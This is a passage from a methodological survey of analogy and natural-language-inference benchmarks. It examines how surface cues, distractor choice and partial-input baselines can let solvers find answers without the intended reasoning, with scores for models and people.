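In an invented example, "A nurse cares for patients until she is exhausted" is analogous to "A candle lights other candles until it burns out" because in both, giving uses up the giver. The candle sentence is also analogous to "A rumor passes from friend to friend" because in both, something spreads without leaving its source. But the nurse and rumor sentences share neither relation.

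The sugar-high cluster shows a milder version of this. The dancer and the angry man both work off their agitation and then calm down. In the weather sentence, calm follows a storm, but nothing works the storm off. All three sentences fit the relation "calm after agitation", so the cluster is defensible, but the weather sentence is a looser match than the two men are to each other.

The researchers inspected each cluster to catch such failures. Clusters of this size contain more than 1,000 pairs, but the writers contributed roughly 340, so the joining step created most of them. The rule against shared words did not cover the pairs created this way. It stopped a writer from repeating the source sentence, but two sentences written for the same source could still resemble each other.

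Some evidence suggests that the clusters are sound. Three people who had not helped build the benchmark independently answered 50 of the one-sentence items, and all three chose the same option on 47. However, the wrong options came from other clusters and were often plainly unrelated, so even a loose analogy would usually have been the best choice.

### What the expansion to longer stories adds

Ye and colleagues used longer stories to test whether models can find a relation among many irrelevant details. They gave GPT-4 only a short request to expand each sentence into a story of a given length. To check the stories, they asked Claude 3 whether each one entailed its original sentence. It answered yes for 95% of the 10-sentence stories and 97% of the 30-sentence ones, but for at most 3% of stories paired with a random sentence.

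This shows that the stories kept their point, but not that analogous stories stayed different on the surface. The researchers did notice that at low settings of GPT-4's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, the stories became repetitive and very similar to each other. At high temperatures, the stories drifted from the original meaning. The researchers chose a temperature of 1 but didn't report how similar the stories still were.

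The published examples suggest two things to look for. The first is a story that quotes its source sentence, such as one about a merchant selling fake gold that ends with "All that glitters is not gold". If many stories do this, a solver can find the quoted line and ignore the rest, which reduces a 10-sentence item to one sentence. A shared stock setting is another possible cue. The fake-gold story and another wrong option, about a man named Gerald, both take place in a small town. This would not help a solver because both options are wrong, but a setting shared by a query and its answer would.

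### AnaloBench's scores in 2024

| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| Tulu 2 (70B), an open model | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far stronger. Even in 2024, they were weaker evidence about the gap between GPT-4 and people than the table suggests. The human scores come from three people who discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer. They answered 50 items at the two shorter lengths and only 30 at the longest, where they got 22 right. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 86%, which includes GPT-4's score. The interval for the one-sentence items also includes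 GPT-4's score.

Some of the paper's figures for the longest stories are also hard to reconcile. The introduction gives the gap between GPT-4 and people as 28.8 percentage points, but the scores in the table differ by 12.6. When Ye and colleagues kept only the items that people had answered correctly, to exclude faulty ones, GPT-4 scored 22.7% at 30 sentences, slightly below chance, compared with 60.7% on the full set.

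The fall from one sentence to ten is much clearer. The share of items on which all three human evaluators agreed also fell, from 94% for one-sentence items to about 70% for the longer ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the longer items being harder, though some expansions may have made the analogies less clear. The evaluators found 30 sentences easier than 10 because the extra details helped them decide between options. It made little difference which model expanded the stories. GPT-4 scored 69.7% and 57.6% on those expanded by Claude.

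In a harder version, models had to pick the ten most analogous stories from a bank of 200. When the stories were one sentence long, 43% of GPT-4 Turbo's top three choices were right. When they were 30 sentences long, 3.9% were right, the same as for the random baseline. The bank of 30-sentence stories was about 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so a model could fail because it handled long inputs badly. Nobody measured human performance on this version, because people would have had to read too much.

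### StoryAnalogy's screening of raters

StoryAnalogy contains 24,388 pairs, which makes it about 70 times as large as AnaloBench. It used crowd workers successfully, but only to rate pairs. Cheng and colleagues had experts write 28 sample analogies, then gave some of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, which generated the candidate pairs.

To qualify as raters, workers scored 80 pairs that three experts had already scored. Some rated how similar the characters, objects and topics were, and others rated how similar the relations were. Workers passed if their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the experts' average. That left 158 people for the first kind of rating and 80 for the second. Five workers then rated each pair. After every batch of one or two thousand pairs, the researchers removed workers whose ratings did not correlate with the other workers' ratings, and experts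 sent the remaining workers written feedback.

Agreement after these steps was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for topics and 0.42 for relations. On 200 pairs, the workers' relation ratings correlated at 0.70 with experts' ratings. The experts' ratings had correlated with each other at about 0.9 on the qualifying set. Cheng and colleagues also removed 142 pairs that raters had marked as broken or toxic.

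None of these checks concerned the form of the sentences. One pair is "I was building a dresser. I had several tools to help" and "I was baking a cake. I had several ingredients to help." Raters gave it 3 out of 3 for relations and 1 out of 3 for topics, so it counts as a fairly good analogy. Yet 7 of its 13 distinct words appear in both stories, an overlap of 0.54 with function words included. The raters followed the instructions, which asked them to judge what the stories were about, and these two stories are about different things.

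Ye and colleagues criticize StoryAnalogy for such patterns. One of their examples, a pair in which magma rises and enters volcanoes while food rises and enters the esophagus, is among the experts' own samples. The model may therefore have learned from its examples to reuse sentence frames, much as the students in Parmar and colleagues' trial picked up "how long", though no experiment has tested this.

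### Trials of different writing methods

AnaloBench and StoryAnalogy differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which of their rules mattered. A few controlled trials have changed the writing method while keeping the task the same, but none used analogies.

*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of writing inference items. A pool of 19 professional annotators wrote 8,500 items with each method. In the standard method, writers saw a premise and three empty boxes. Other methods replaced the premise with a whole paragraph or filled the boxes with text for the writers to edit. The researchers then trained a model on each set and measured how often it found the label from the hypothesis alone, how often it did so with both sentences, and how much the training helped it on eight other language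 tasks.

| What the writers saw | Hypothesis alone | Both sentences | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| A paragraph as the premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Boxes containing the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Boxes containing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |

Having writers edit a copy of the premise instead of starting with an empty box removed most of the cue, bringing accuracy from the written sentence alone closer to the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy with both sentences fell by only two points, so careless labels can't explain the drop. When writers started with empty boxes, 231 of 255 uses of *never* were in contradictions. When the boxes already contained the premise, none of the four words most predictive of the label was a negation. Writers took about the same time either way.

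Even so, Bowman and colleagues count the trial as a failure, because they wanted better training data and every change made the data less useful for training. That includes a fifth method, in which writers had to write a sentence that was true of one premise but not of a similar one. The first column matters more than the last for somebody building a test, and the researchers suggest that these methods may help with evaluation data.

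Copying the premise into the hypothesis boxes works because all three hypotheses start from the same words, so overlap no longer distinguishes them. The equivalent in an analogy benchmark would be to start the right and wrong options from the same text, since starting only the right answer from the source sentence would give it away.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used programs instead of writers to collect sentence pairs. One program searched news and Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences, and another matched English sentences with translations of related foreign-language sentences. Crowd workers only labeled the pairs, so the same budget paid for about twice as many items.

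Negation was no longer a strong sign of contradiction in the new items, but overlap between premise and hypothesis became a much stronger sign of entailment. When crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for news sentences, the average overlap was 0.24 for entailments and 0.18 for the other labels. In the automatically matched news pairs, it was 0.47 for entailments and about 0.22 for the others. This is probably because two sentences from a news archive seldom entail each other unless one is nearly a copy of the other, as in a pair about the owner of Burger King where only a few words differ.

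A model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect this cue, because overlap depends on both sentences. Vania and colleagues found that models trained on the automatic pairs did worse on other tasks, and concluded that crowd writing was still the best method known.

A third trial, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), randomly assigned crowd workers to one of four methods for writing multiple-choice questions. Asking writers to explain their questions did not, by itself, make the questions harder for models. The questions did get harder when researchers trained the writers and then repeatedly collected questions, sent feedback, and kept only the writers whom experts judged good enough. With this method, the gap between people and models was on average twice as large as with the basic method on questions where human validators all agreed. The benefit disappeared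 when other crowd workers gave the feedback and chose which writers to keep.

Despite the failed crowd work for AnaloBench, this result suggests that crowd workers can write good items if experts stay closely involved. It doesn't show that the harder questions had fewer surface cues, because a question can also be hard for a model if it requires more knowledge. Benchmark authors would still need to measure the cues directly.

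### A checklist for writers and reviewers

Only an informal pilot supports the use of random words. The advice on starting text and expert feedback comes from controlled trials of other tasks.

| Who | What to do | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the instructions | Use varied sample items, or none | "How long" appeared in 68% of questions with samples and 38% without (Parmar and colleagues) |
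| Authors of the instructions | Give each writer random words to include | Writers in a pilot produced more creative sentences (Ye and colleagues) |
| Authors of the instructions | Start right and wrong answers from the same text | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 57.9% to 40.4% (Bowman and colleagues) |
| Writers | Vary negation, sentence form and function words as well as topic | Counting all words solves the empty-cup item, although no content word matches |
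| Experts | Train writers and send them feedback between rounds | The gap between people and models doubled with expert feedback, but crowd feedback did not help (*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*) |
| Reviewers | Count words and phrases across the whole set | GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in over 10,000 contradictions, and every contradiction in a sample was correct (Proebsting and Poliak) |
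| Reviewers | Balance a telling word across answers before rejecting items | Removing contradictions with *no* makes the word a sign of the other labels (Gururangan and colleagues) |
| Reviewers | Rate sentence form separately from topic | Two stories with an overlap of 0.54 scored only 1 out of 3 for similar topics (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Reviewers | Check every pair that comes from joining other pairs | Most pairs in AnaloBench's clusters had no writer who compared the two sentences |
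| Reviewers | Measure overlap again after any change of method or rewriting by a model | Automatic matching weakened the negation cue but raised the overlap of entailments to 0.47 (Vania and colleagues) |

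## Choosing wrong answers so that similarity does not decide

Whether surface similarity helps a solver depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one. Suppose the right answer shares one word in ten with the query. A program that counts shared words will find it if the wrong options share none, but will choose a wrong option that shares five words in ten.

Test designers call a wrong option a distractor. A near distractor resembles the query on the surface, and a far distractor does not. AnaloBench draws its distractors at random from other clusters, so most of them are far. Other benchmarks choose theirs deliberately, which can prevent a model from succeeding by picking the option most similar to the query but let it succeed by picking the least similar one.

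### How ARN combines near and far

ARN, a benchmark of short narratives, has 1,096 items. In each, the solver reads a query story and picks which of two other stories is analogous to it. Sourati and colleagues started from 2,500 stories that crowd workers had written to illustrate English proverbs, ten for each proverb. They count two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb or proverbs with the same meaning.

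For surface similarity, they had GPT-3.5 list five elements of each story: its characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations. They computed the embedding similarity between two stories' lists for each element, and counted a match when it reached a threshold they had set by hand. They then built the items as follows:

1. For distractors, they took pairs of stories that matched on some element but illustrated different proverbs. A distractor with three or more matches is near, and one with fewer is far.
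2. For the far analogy, they took the story with the same proverb whose embedding was least similar to the query's.
3. The collection had no near analogies, so GPT-3.5 wrote them, using the query's proverb and synonyms of its surface elements. The researchers then edited the results.
4. They combined each of the 548 pairs of query and distractor with both a far analogy and a near one.

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one item to show why a near distractor is wrong. In the query, Johnny has too many projects and deadlines, keeps working hard, and gets a raise. In the near distractor, a diligent employee decides to slack off after his boss refuses him a raise. This story is the wrong answer because it ends in rejection, while Johnny's ends in reward. In the far analogy, a woman devastated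 by a breakup lets a friend talk her into going to a party, where she meets a man, and their second anniversary is tomorrow.

### The reverse cue

A solver that always picks the story more similar to the query should get nearly every item right when a near analogy is paired with a far distractor, and nearly every item wrong when a far analogy is paired with a near distractor. In the other two combinations, the options should be about equally similar to the query, so it should score about 50%. Averaged over all four combinations, its score should be about 50%, the same as guessing.

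Sourati and colleagues ran such a solver using the embedding model Sentence-BERT. The last column of the table gives the score of the opposite rule, which is 100 minus the baseline's score.

| Analogy | Distractor | Items | More similar story, expected | More similar story, measured | Less similar story, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | far | 294 | 100% | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| near | near | 254 | 50% | 71.5% | 28.5% |
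| far | far | 294 | 50% | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| far | near | 254 | 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | | | 50% | 42.3% | 57.7% |

In the third row, both options are supposedly far from the query, yet the correct one is the less similar of the two in 87% of the items. A program that always picks the less similar story, without understanding either one, would average 93% on the two kinds of item with far analogies, where people scored 94%.

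How the researchers selected far analogies is enough to cause this. For each query, they took the least similar of at least nine other stories with the same proverb. Suppose, for simplicity, that these stories are no more similar to the query on average than the distractor is. With nine candidates and the distractor, each of the ten stories is equally likely to be the least similar. The chosen analogy is more similar to the query than the distractor only if the distractor is the least similar of the ten, which would happen 10% of the time, compared with the measured 12.6%.

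Real stories depart from this simple model in both directions. A shared proverb probably raises similarity a little, but the distractors were chosen because they match the query on some element, so even a "far" distractor has something in common with the query.

Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that when a far analogy is paired with a near distractor, a solver could do very well by choosing the less similar story. They think it highly unlikely that models did this, because they ran each item separately and a model had no chance to work out the rule. The scores of models that saw no examples support this view. GPT-4 got only 29.1% of those items right, so it mostly chose the more similar story.

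Solved examples could teach a model to pick the less similar story. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 received such examples, their scores on far analogies rose by close to 10 points and their scores on near analogies fell, which is consistent with learning this rule. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because examples with only near analogies, where the more similar story is usually right, had the same effect. Training a model on ARN items would be riskier, since the model would see the pattern hundreds of times.

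Writing style may also identify the near analogies, because GPT-3.5 drafted them, while crowd workers wrote the queries and distractors. One near analogy begins, "As a concerned parent, my ultimate goal was to ensure my daughter's safety", and another has "two lifelong buddies" who stumble upon a mysterious box. The crowd workers' stories are plainer and often ungrammatical. A solver that recognizes the polished style could pick the right story without reading the query. If it chose the story less similar to the query whenever both looked human-written, it might do well on all four kinds of item. Training a classifier to tell the two styles apart would show how serious this problem is.

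In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary experiments that the format of one query and two options was trivially solvable, and they turned ARN into a ranking task with many candidates per query. They don't say why the format was so easy, so their finding doesn't prove that either cue was responsible.

### Balancing the distractors

An older set of word analogies, described in Petersen and van der Plas's comparison of models with people, avoids the reverse cue. Psychologists gave participants three words of an analogy and two options for the fourth. In tarantula : spider :: bee : ?, the answer is *insect*. In one version the wrong option is *hive*, which is closer to *bee* than *insect* is. In the other it is *yellow*, which is less close. The set includes both versions for near and far analogies.

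Always choosing the closer word gets every *yellow* version right and every *hive* version wrong, so it scores 50%. Always choosing the more distant word also scores 50%. The psychologists compared each distractor with the right answer, whereas Sourati and colleagues compared each distractor in ARN with a fixed threshold.

The two distractors have to stay in separate items. If *hive*, *insect* and *yellow* appeared together, the right answer would always rank second in similarity, and a solver could learn to pick it on that basis.

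A similar repair to ARN would give each far analogy two distractors in separate items, one slightly more similar to the query than the analogy is and one slightly less. The baseline would also need a different embedding model. Sentence-BERT was used both to select the far analogies and as the baseline, so its low scores on them partly reflect the selection. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared task on the similarity of stories, has the same problem. Its organizers used their own embedding model to find candidate stories, and they warn that comparing that model with others on the data is potentially unfair.

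### ARN's scores by combination

| Solver | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1% | 81.3% | 50.4% | 21.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 29.1% | 68.1% |
| UnifiedQA-11B | 60.7% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 62.8% |
| People | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 96.0% |

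These results from 2023 and 2024 no longer measure what current models can do, but they show why an average is not enough. The average scores of GPT-3.5 and UnifiedQA-11B, a smaller model trained to answer questions, differ by only 2.5 points, but their scores on far analogies with near distractors differ by 53 points. On those analogies, GPT-3.5 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, which is better evidence that surface similarity misled it than its average of 60%.

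UnifiedQA-11B's high score in that column is harder to interpret. Sourati and colleagues attribute it to training in a question-answering format. The model can't have used the reverse cue alone, because it would then have scored below 50% on near analogies with far distractors. Its result also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked for the most similar story instead of the best analogy, its score on far analogies with near distractors fell from 74.6% to 52.9%, and GPT-4's fell from 29.1% to 17.7%.

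The human scores come from two research assistants who answered 120 items, 30 of each kind. They agreed closely (kappa 0.87), so the answer key is probably sound. They too found far analogies with near distractors the hardest, but their scores varied by only about seven points across the four kinds of item, compared with 65 points for GPT-4.

The researchers also left out the distractors based on each element in turn, and found that distractors sharing actions with the query misled GPT-4 and most other models the most. ARN classes actions as surface elements, but in Gentner's theory an action that connects two characters is a relation. Some near distractors therefore have relational similarity to the query, and a model that chooses one may be matching individual relations while missing how they fit together. That is still a mistake on this benchmark, but a more sophisticated one than matching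 names or places.

### StoryAnalogy's two ratings

ARN's labels divide similarity into near and far. StoryAnalogy keeps its crowd workers' two ratings, one for entities and topics and one for relations, each from 0 to 3, so a designer can choose the cutoff later. Cheng and colleagues combine a pair's average ratings into an analogy score:

analogy score = relation similarity / (1 + entity similarity)

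The score is high when the relations match and the entities do not. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero.

| Pair of stories | Entity similarity | Relation similarity | Analogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stream becomes a river; a child becomes an adult | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| Tom has the wrong key; Jane has the wrong password | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| A man's memory is in fragments; a man's memories are a confused mess | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
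| A student learns from a book; a cat practices hunting a mouse | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.78 |

The score for the stream and the child is 2.8 / 1.6 = 1.75. The two stories about memory have the highest possible rating for relations, but they are nearly the same story, so their score is only 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81.

The last two rows show a weakness of the formula. The memory stories match in almost every way, while the student and the cat match poorly in both entities and relations, yet the two pairs get nearly equal scores. Someone who sees only a score of 0.8 can't tell a literal match from a weak analogy. The two separate ratings are more useful for choosing distractors, because a good near distractor needs high entity similarity and low relation similarity.

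Embedding similarity barely predicts the analogy score. Cheng and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 had an average correlation of 0.37 with the entity ratings and 0.27 with the relation ratings, but only 0.01 with the analogy score. Across eight embedding methods, the average correlation with the analogy score ranged from -0.03 to 0.11. The crowd's scores correlated at 0.63 with those of experts.

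The near-zero correlation is partly a result of how the score is defined. The score rises with relation similarity and falls with entity similarity, so a measure that rises with both predicts it poorly because the two effects largely cancel. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that embeddings contain no information about relations. It is still useful to a test designer, because neither the most similar nor the least similar pairs tend to have the highest scores.

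### StoryAnalogy's multiple-choice questions

That protection disappears if the designer turns the pairs into questions with badly chosen wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues built 360 multiple-choice questions from pairs with entity similarity below 1 and relation similarity above 2. The wrong answers to each question were two random stories and one near distractor, whose nouns had embeddings similar to those of the nouns in the source story. The near distractor had to share less than half its words with the source so that it wouldn't be almost a copy.

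In one question, the source story is "Carbonic acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in rock." The right answer is about salty ocean water that erodes metal and corals that thrive on it. The near distractor describes plant roots and acids breaking up rock, and the random options are about population growth and recycling.

| Solver | Near distractor | Right answer | Either random story |
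|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| FlanT5-xxl | 37.2% | 45.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 37.1% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT | 59.5% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.7% | 28.6% | 11.7% |

People answered 85.7% of the questions correctly, while ChatGPT answered 32.4%. ChatGPT rejected the random stories over 90% of the time, so it wasn't just guessing, even though its score was close to chance. But it chose the near distractor almost twice as often as the right answer. If all three distractors had been random, the same model might have looked competent.

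The random stories have another use, even though these models rarely chose them. Like the right answer, they have little surface similarity to the source, so a solver that picks the least similar option will often choose one of them. Without them, the right answer would nearly always be the less similar option, as it is with ARN's far analogies.

To study how models handle near distractors, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, kept only the right answer and the distractor with similar nouns. They showed each question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and counted it as solved only if the model was right both times. A model therefore can't gain by favoring one position, but it can still use the reverse cue and pick the option with less similar nouns.

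Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of models reading a source story with either its analogue or its distractor. In the middle layers of one model, the classifier told the two kinds of pair apart with an average accuracy of 82.9%, which they take as a sign that the model represents analogical structure. But the distractors were designed to have nouns similar to those in the source story, while the analogues have dissimilar entities, so the classifier could succeed by detecting similar nouns. Training it on pairs matched for noun similarity would separate the two explanations.

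A second measurement in the same work is less exposed to this problem. When the model answered correctly, more words were each other's closest match between the source and the analogue than between the source and the distractor, even though similar nouns should have favored the distractor.

### Distractors made by reordering events

The near distractors in ARN and StoryAnalogy are separate stories, so their wording differs from the right answer's. *ParallelPARC* (Sultan, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) removes most of that difference by making each distractor from the right answer. Its benchmark has 310 analogies between paragraphs about scientific processes, such as how bats use echolocation and how submarines use sonar.

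To make a distractor, GPT-4 listed the events in the right answer, found two where one has to come before the other, and swapped them. It then wrote a paragraph that followed the new order. In the sonar distractor, submarines interpret the echo before they emit the sound waves. Each event still matches one in the bat paragraph, but the causal order does not. In Gentner's terms, the swap changes the higher-order relations while keeping the first-order relations the same.

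Counting words barely helps to distinguish the right answer from the distractor here. The published sonar distractor contains every word in the right answer and adds only *after*, *interpreting*, *these* and *finally*. Such additions could become a cue if GPT-4 often uses words like *after* and *finally* to connect the sentences in a reordered paragraph, so they are worth counting across the set.

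Sultan and colleagues tested solvers on a basic version, with three random distractors, and an advanced version, with the reordered ones.

| Solver | Random distractors | Reordered distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| ChatGPT | 74.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 87.4% | 62.6% |
| FlanT5-XXL | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 83.2% |
| People | 100% | 96% |

In the advanced version, a solver that recognizes the right topic and then guesses between the two paragraphs about it would score 50%. ChatGPT and Gemini Pro scored not far above that. In 92% of its mistakes, GPT-4 chose the distractor made from the right answer. The human participants had already received feedback on a related task. They answered only 25 basic and 50 advanced items, so their four-point drop could easily be due to chance.

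In a yes-or-no version, GPT-4 and people judged whether two paragraphs were analogous. GPT-4 got 79.5% right and people 79%, but they made opposite mistakes. GPT-4 accepted 95% of the true analogies and wrongly accepted 65% of the reordered distractors. People rejected every distractor but also 42% of the true analogies. After people saw examples of their errors, their score rose to 92.5%. GPT-4's score stayed about the same after it was given examples of its own errors.

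Reordering also has a drawback, because many of the distractors describe something impossible. For example, a submarine can't interpret an echo before it has sent out a sound. A solver that knows how sonar works can reject that paragraph without reading about the bats, so the item partly measures knowledge of science. One remedy would be to reorder the events in the query too for half of the items, so that the impossible paragraph is the right answer half the time.

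Not all of the distractors are wrong answers, either. When team members checked 100 of them, 10 came from paragraphs with no dependent events to swap. Of the remaining 90, 89% were correct distractors. The failures included incoherent paragraphs and badly chosen swaps. If the order of two events doesn't matter, swapping them leaves a valid analogy that the answer key marks as wrong.

### When the options give away the answer

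Sultan and colleagues also noticed that a distractor made from the right answer can reveal it. If the other two options were random paragraphs, the right answer would always be one of the two options that looked almost identical, and a solver could score 50% by ignoring the query and guessing between them. The researchers therefore used only one random paragraph and added a reordered copy of it. The four options then form two pairs of lookalikes, so the same strategy scores 25%.

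RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, had a more serious form of this fault. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one missing and offers eight options. The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its size or color. In a simplified example with four options, the right answer is a large black triangle, and the others are a small black triangle, a large white triangle and a large black circle. Three of the four are large, three are black and three are triangles, so a solver can find the right answer without looking at the grid by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

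A later version, I-RAVEN, fixed this by copying every option at each step and changing one attribute in the copies. For example, a large black triangle gets a small copy, and then each of the two gets a white copy. The four options are large and black, small and black, large and white, and small and white. Each size and each color appears twice, so a majority vote is a tie. Changing a third attribute doubles the set to the eight options that the puzzles need.

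Text benchmarks can have the same fault when the designer makes several distractors by editing the right answer. Each distractor resembles the right answer more than it resembles the other distractors, so the right answer is the option most similar to the others. The trials of writing methods suggest starting every option from the same text, but this helps only if that text is not the right answer.

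The cue can arise even if nobody edits the right answer. *VASR* (2022), a benchmark of analogies between images, includes distractors that each satisfy only part of the analogy. In one item, the right answer shows a monkey in a particular situation. Two distractors show a similar situation without a monkey, and a third shows a monkey in a different situation. These distractors are much harder to dismiss than random images, but the right answer is the only option that has something in common with each of the others. If an image with neither feature replaced one of the two without a monkey, each feature would appear in two of the four options, but the new distractor would be easy to reject.

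## Testing a benchmark with part of each item hidden

The cue in RAVEN's options came to light because a solver could find the answer without looking at the grid. Benchmark authors can look for such faults without knowing what the cue is. They hide the part of each item that the intended skill needs and count how often a solver still gets the answer right. Linzen's solver that ignored the first word pair was a partial-input baseline of this kind. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the usual procedure:

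1. Choose which part of the item the solver may see.
2. Remove the rest from every training item and every test item.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test items.

The accuracy should then be compared with that of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A language model can be prompted instead of trained in step 3, but prompting usually reveals fewer of the cues that give away the answer.

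### Labeling hypotheses without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighboring words, to label SNLI's hypotheses without the premise. It labeled 67% correctly, while always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later corpus that covers more genres, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

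"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that cues in the hypothesis are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. This slightly overstates the result, because a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets some answers right by luck. If it knows the label for a share k of the items and guesses among three labels on the rest, its accuracy on SNLI is k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.67, so k is about one half. For MultiNLI, k is about 0.3.

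Using a better classifier improves accuracy only slightly. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only version of BERT reached 70.1% on SNLI, so word counts had already captured most of the information about the labels in the hypotheses.

### Easy and hard items

The baseline can also be used to separate easy items from hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if fastText had labeled it correctly and hard if it had not, then tested three models that were given both sentences. The best, a neural network called DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one MultiNLI test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

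They took the gap as evidence that the models rely heavily on cues. But a model that used only the cues fastText used would get every hard item wrong, since those are the items fastText got wrong. DIIN solved nearly three quarters of them, so it must have used the premise a good deal.

Gururangan and colleagues' hard set mixes items that have no clear cue with items whose cue is misleading. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) isolated the misleading ones. They searched SNLI's training hypotheses for words and phrases that came with one label more than 80% of the time, and counted a test item as hard only if every such word or phrase in it pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 98.9% on their easy items, 75.8% on their hard items and 82.7% on Gururangan and colleagues' hard items. The gap between easy and hard items was smaller for better models, but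 it did not close.

Some of the remaining items may be mislabeled. In one of Liu and colleagues' hard items, a bare-chested man is fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The item is labeled entailment, while the word *no* is a cue for contradiction and *his way* is a cue for neutral. Neutral looks like the better label, since a bare-chested man can have chest hair. Such errors will tend to collect in any hard set, because the cues usually agree with the correct label and so disagree with a wrong one.

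### A test for single words

A baseline's accuracy shows that there is a cue somewhere, but an author who wants to fix the items has to know which words carry it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that takes one word at a time:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in items with a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word is unrelated to the label. With three equally common labels, p0 is 1/3. The denominator is the standard error of the share, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one.

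If a word occurs in 400 three-way items and 220 of them have the same label, then p̂ is 0.55, the standard error is √(0.2222/400) = 0.0236, and z is 0.2167/0.0236, or about 9.2. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, so they divided a significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 to avoid flagging words by chance. The resulting threshold is a z of about 5, which this word far exceeds.

The table compares z with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used, for three invented words.

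| Occurrences | With one label | Share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 220 | 55% | 0.50 | 9.2 |
| 40,000 | 14,400 | 36% | 0.08 | 11.3 |

PMI depends only on the share, so it gives the first two words the same score and the third a score near zero, even though the third has the highest z. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were *for* and *to*, which a person reading the items would be unlikely to pick out.

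Small biases of this kind do affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words in place of whole items. For each label, the model assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to that label when given the 50 words with the highest z than when given the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect in real sentences could differ.

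Collecting more data the same way doesn't weaken a surface cue. In a two-label model of a biased writer, the writer discards a sentence with probability r whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, and starts again. The word then ends up with the favored label in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases, or 56% if r is 0.2. This share doesn't change as the dataset grows, but the z-score for its difference from 50% rises with the square root of the number of examples containing the word. A high z-score in a huge dataset may therefore reflect a tiny cue, and z-scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

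Most analogy benchmarks are too small for a z-test on single words to reliably find the words that give away answers. For multiple-choice items, an author can count every option that contains a word and compare the share that are right answers with p0, the share expected by chance, which is one divided by the number of options. In a two-option benchmark, a word that occurs in 16 options, all of them right answers, gets a z of only 4.0. A set of a few hundred items can therefore pass the test because few words occur often enough to fail it.

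### Is every informative word an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even *amazing* should not predict a positive movie review, because a competent reader knows that it can follow *not* or be sarcastic. They accept that the word is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews, but their claim is about testing whether a machine understands the reviews.

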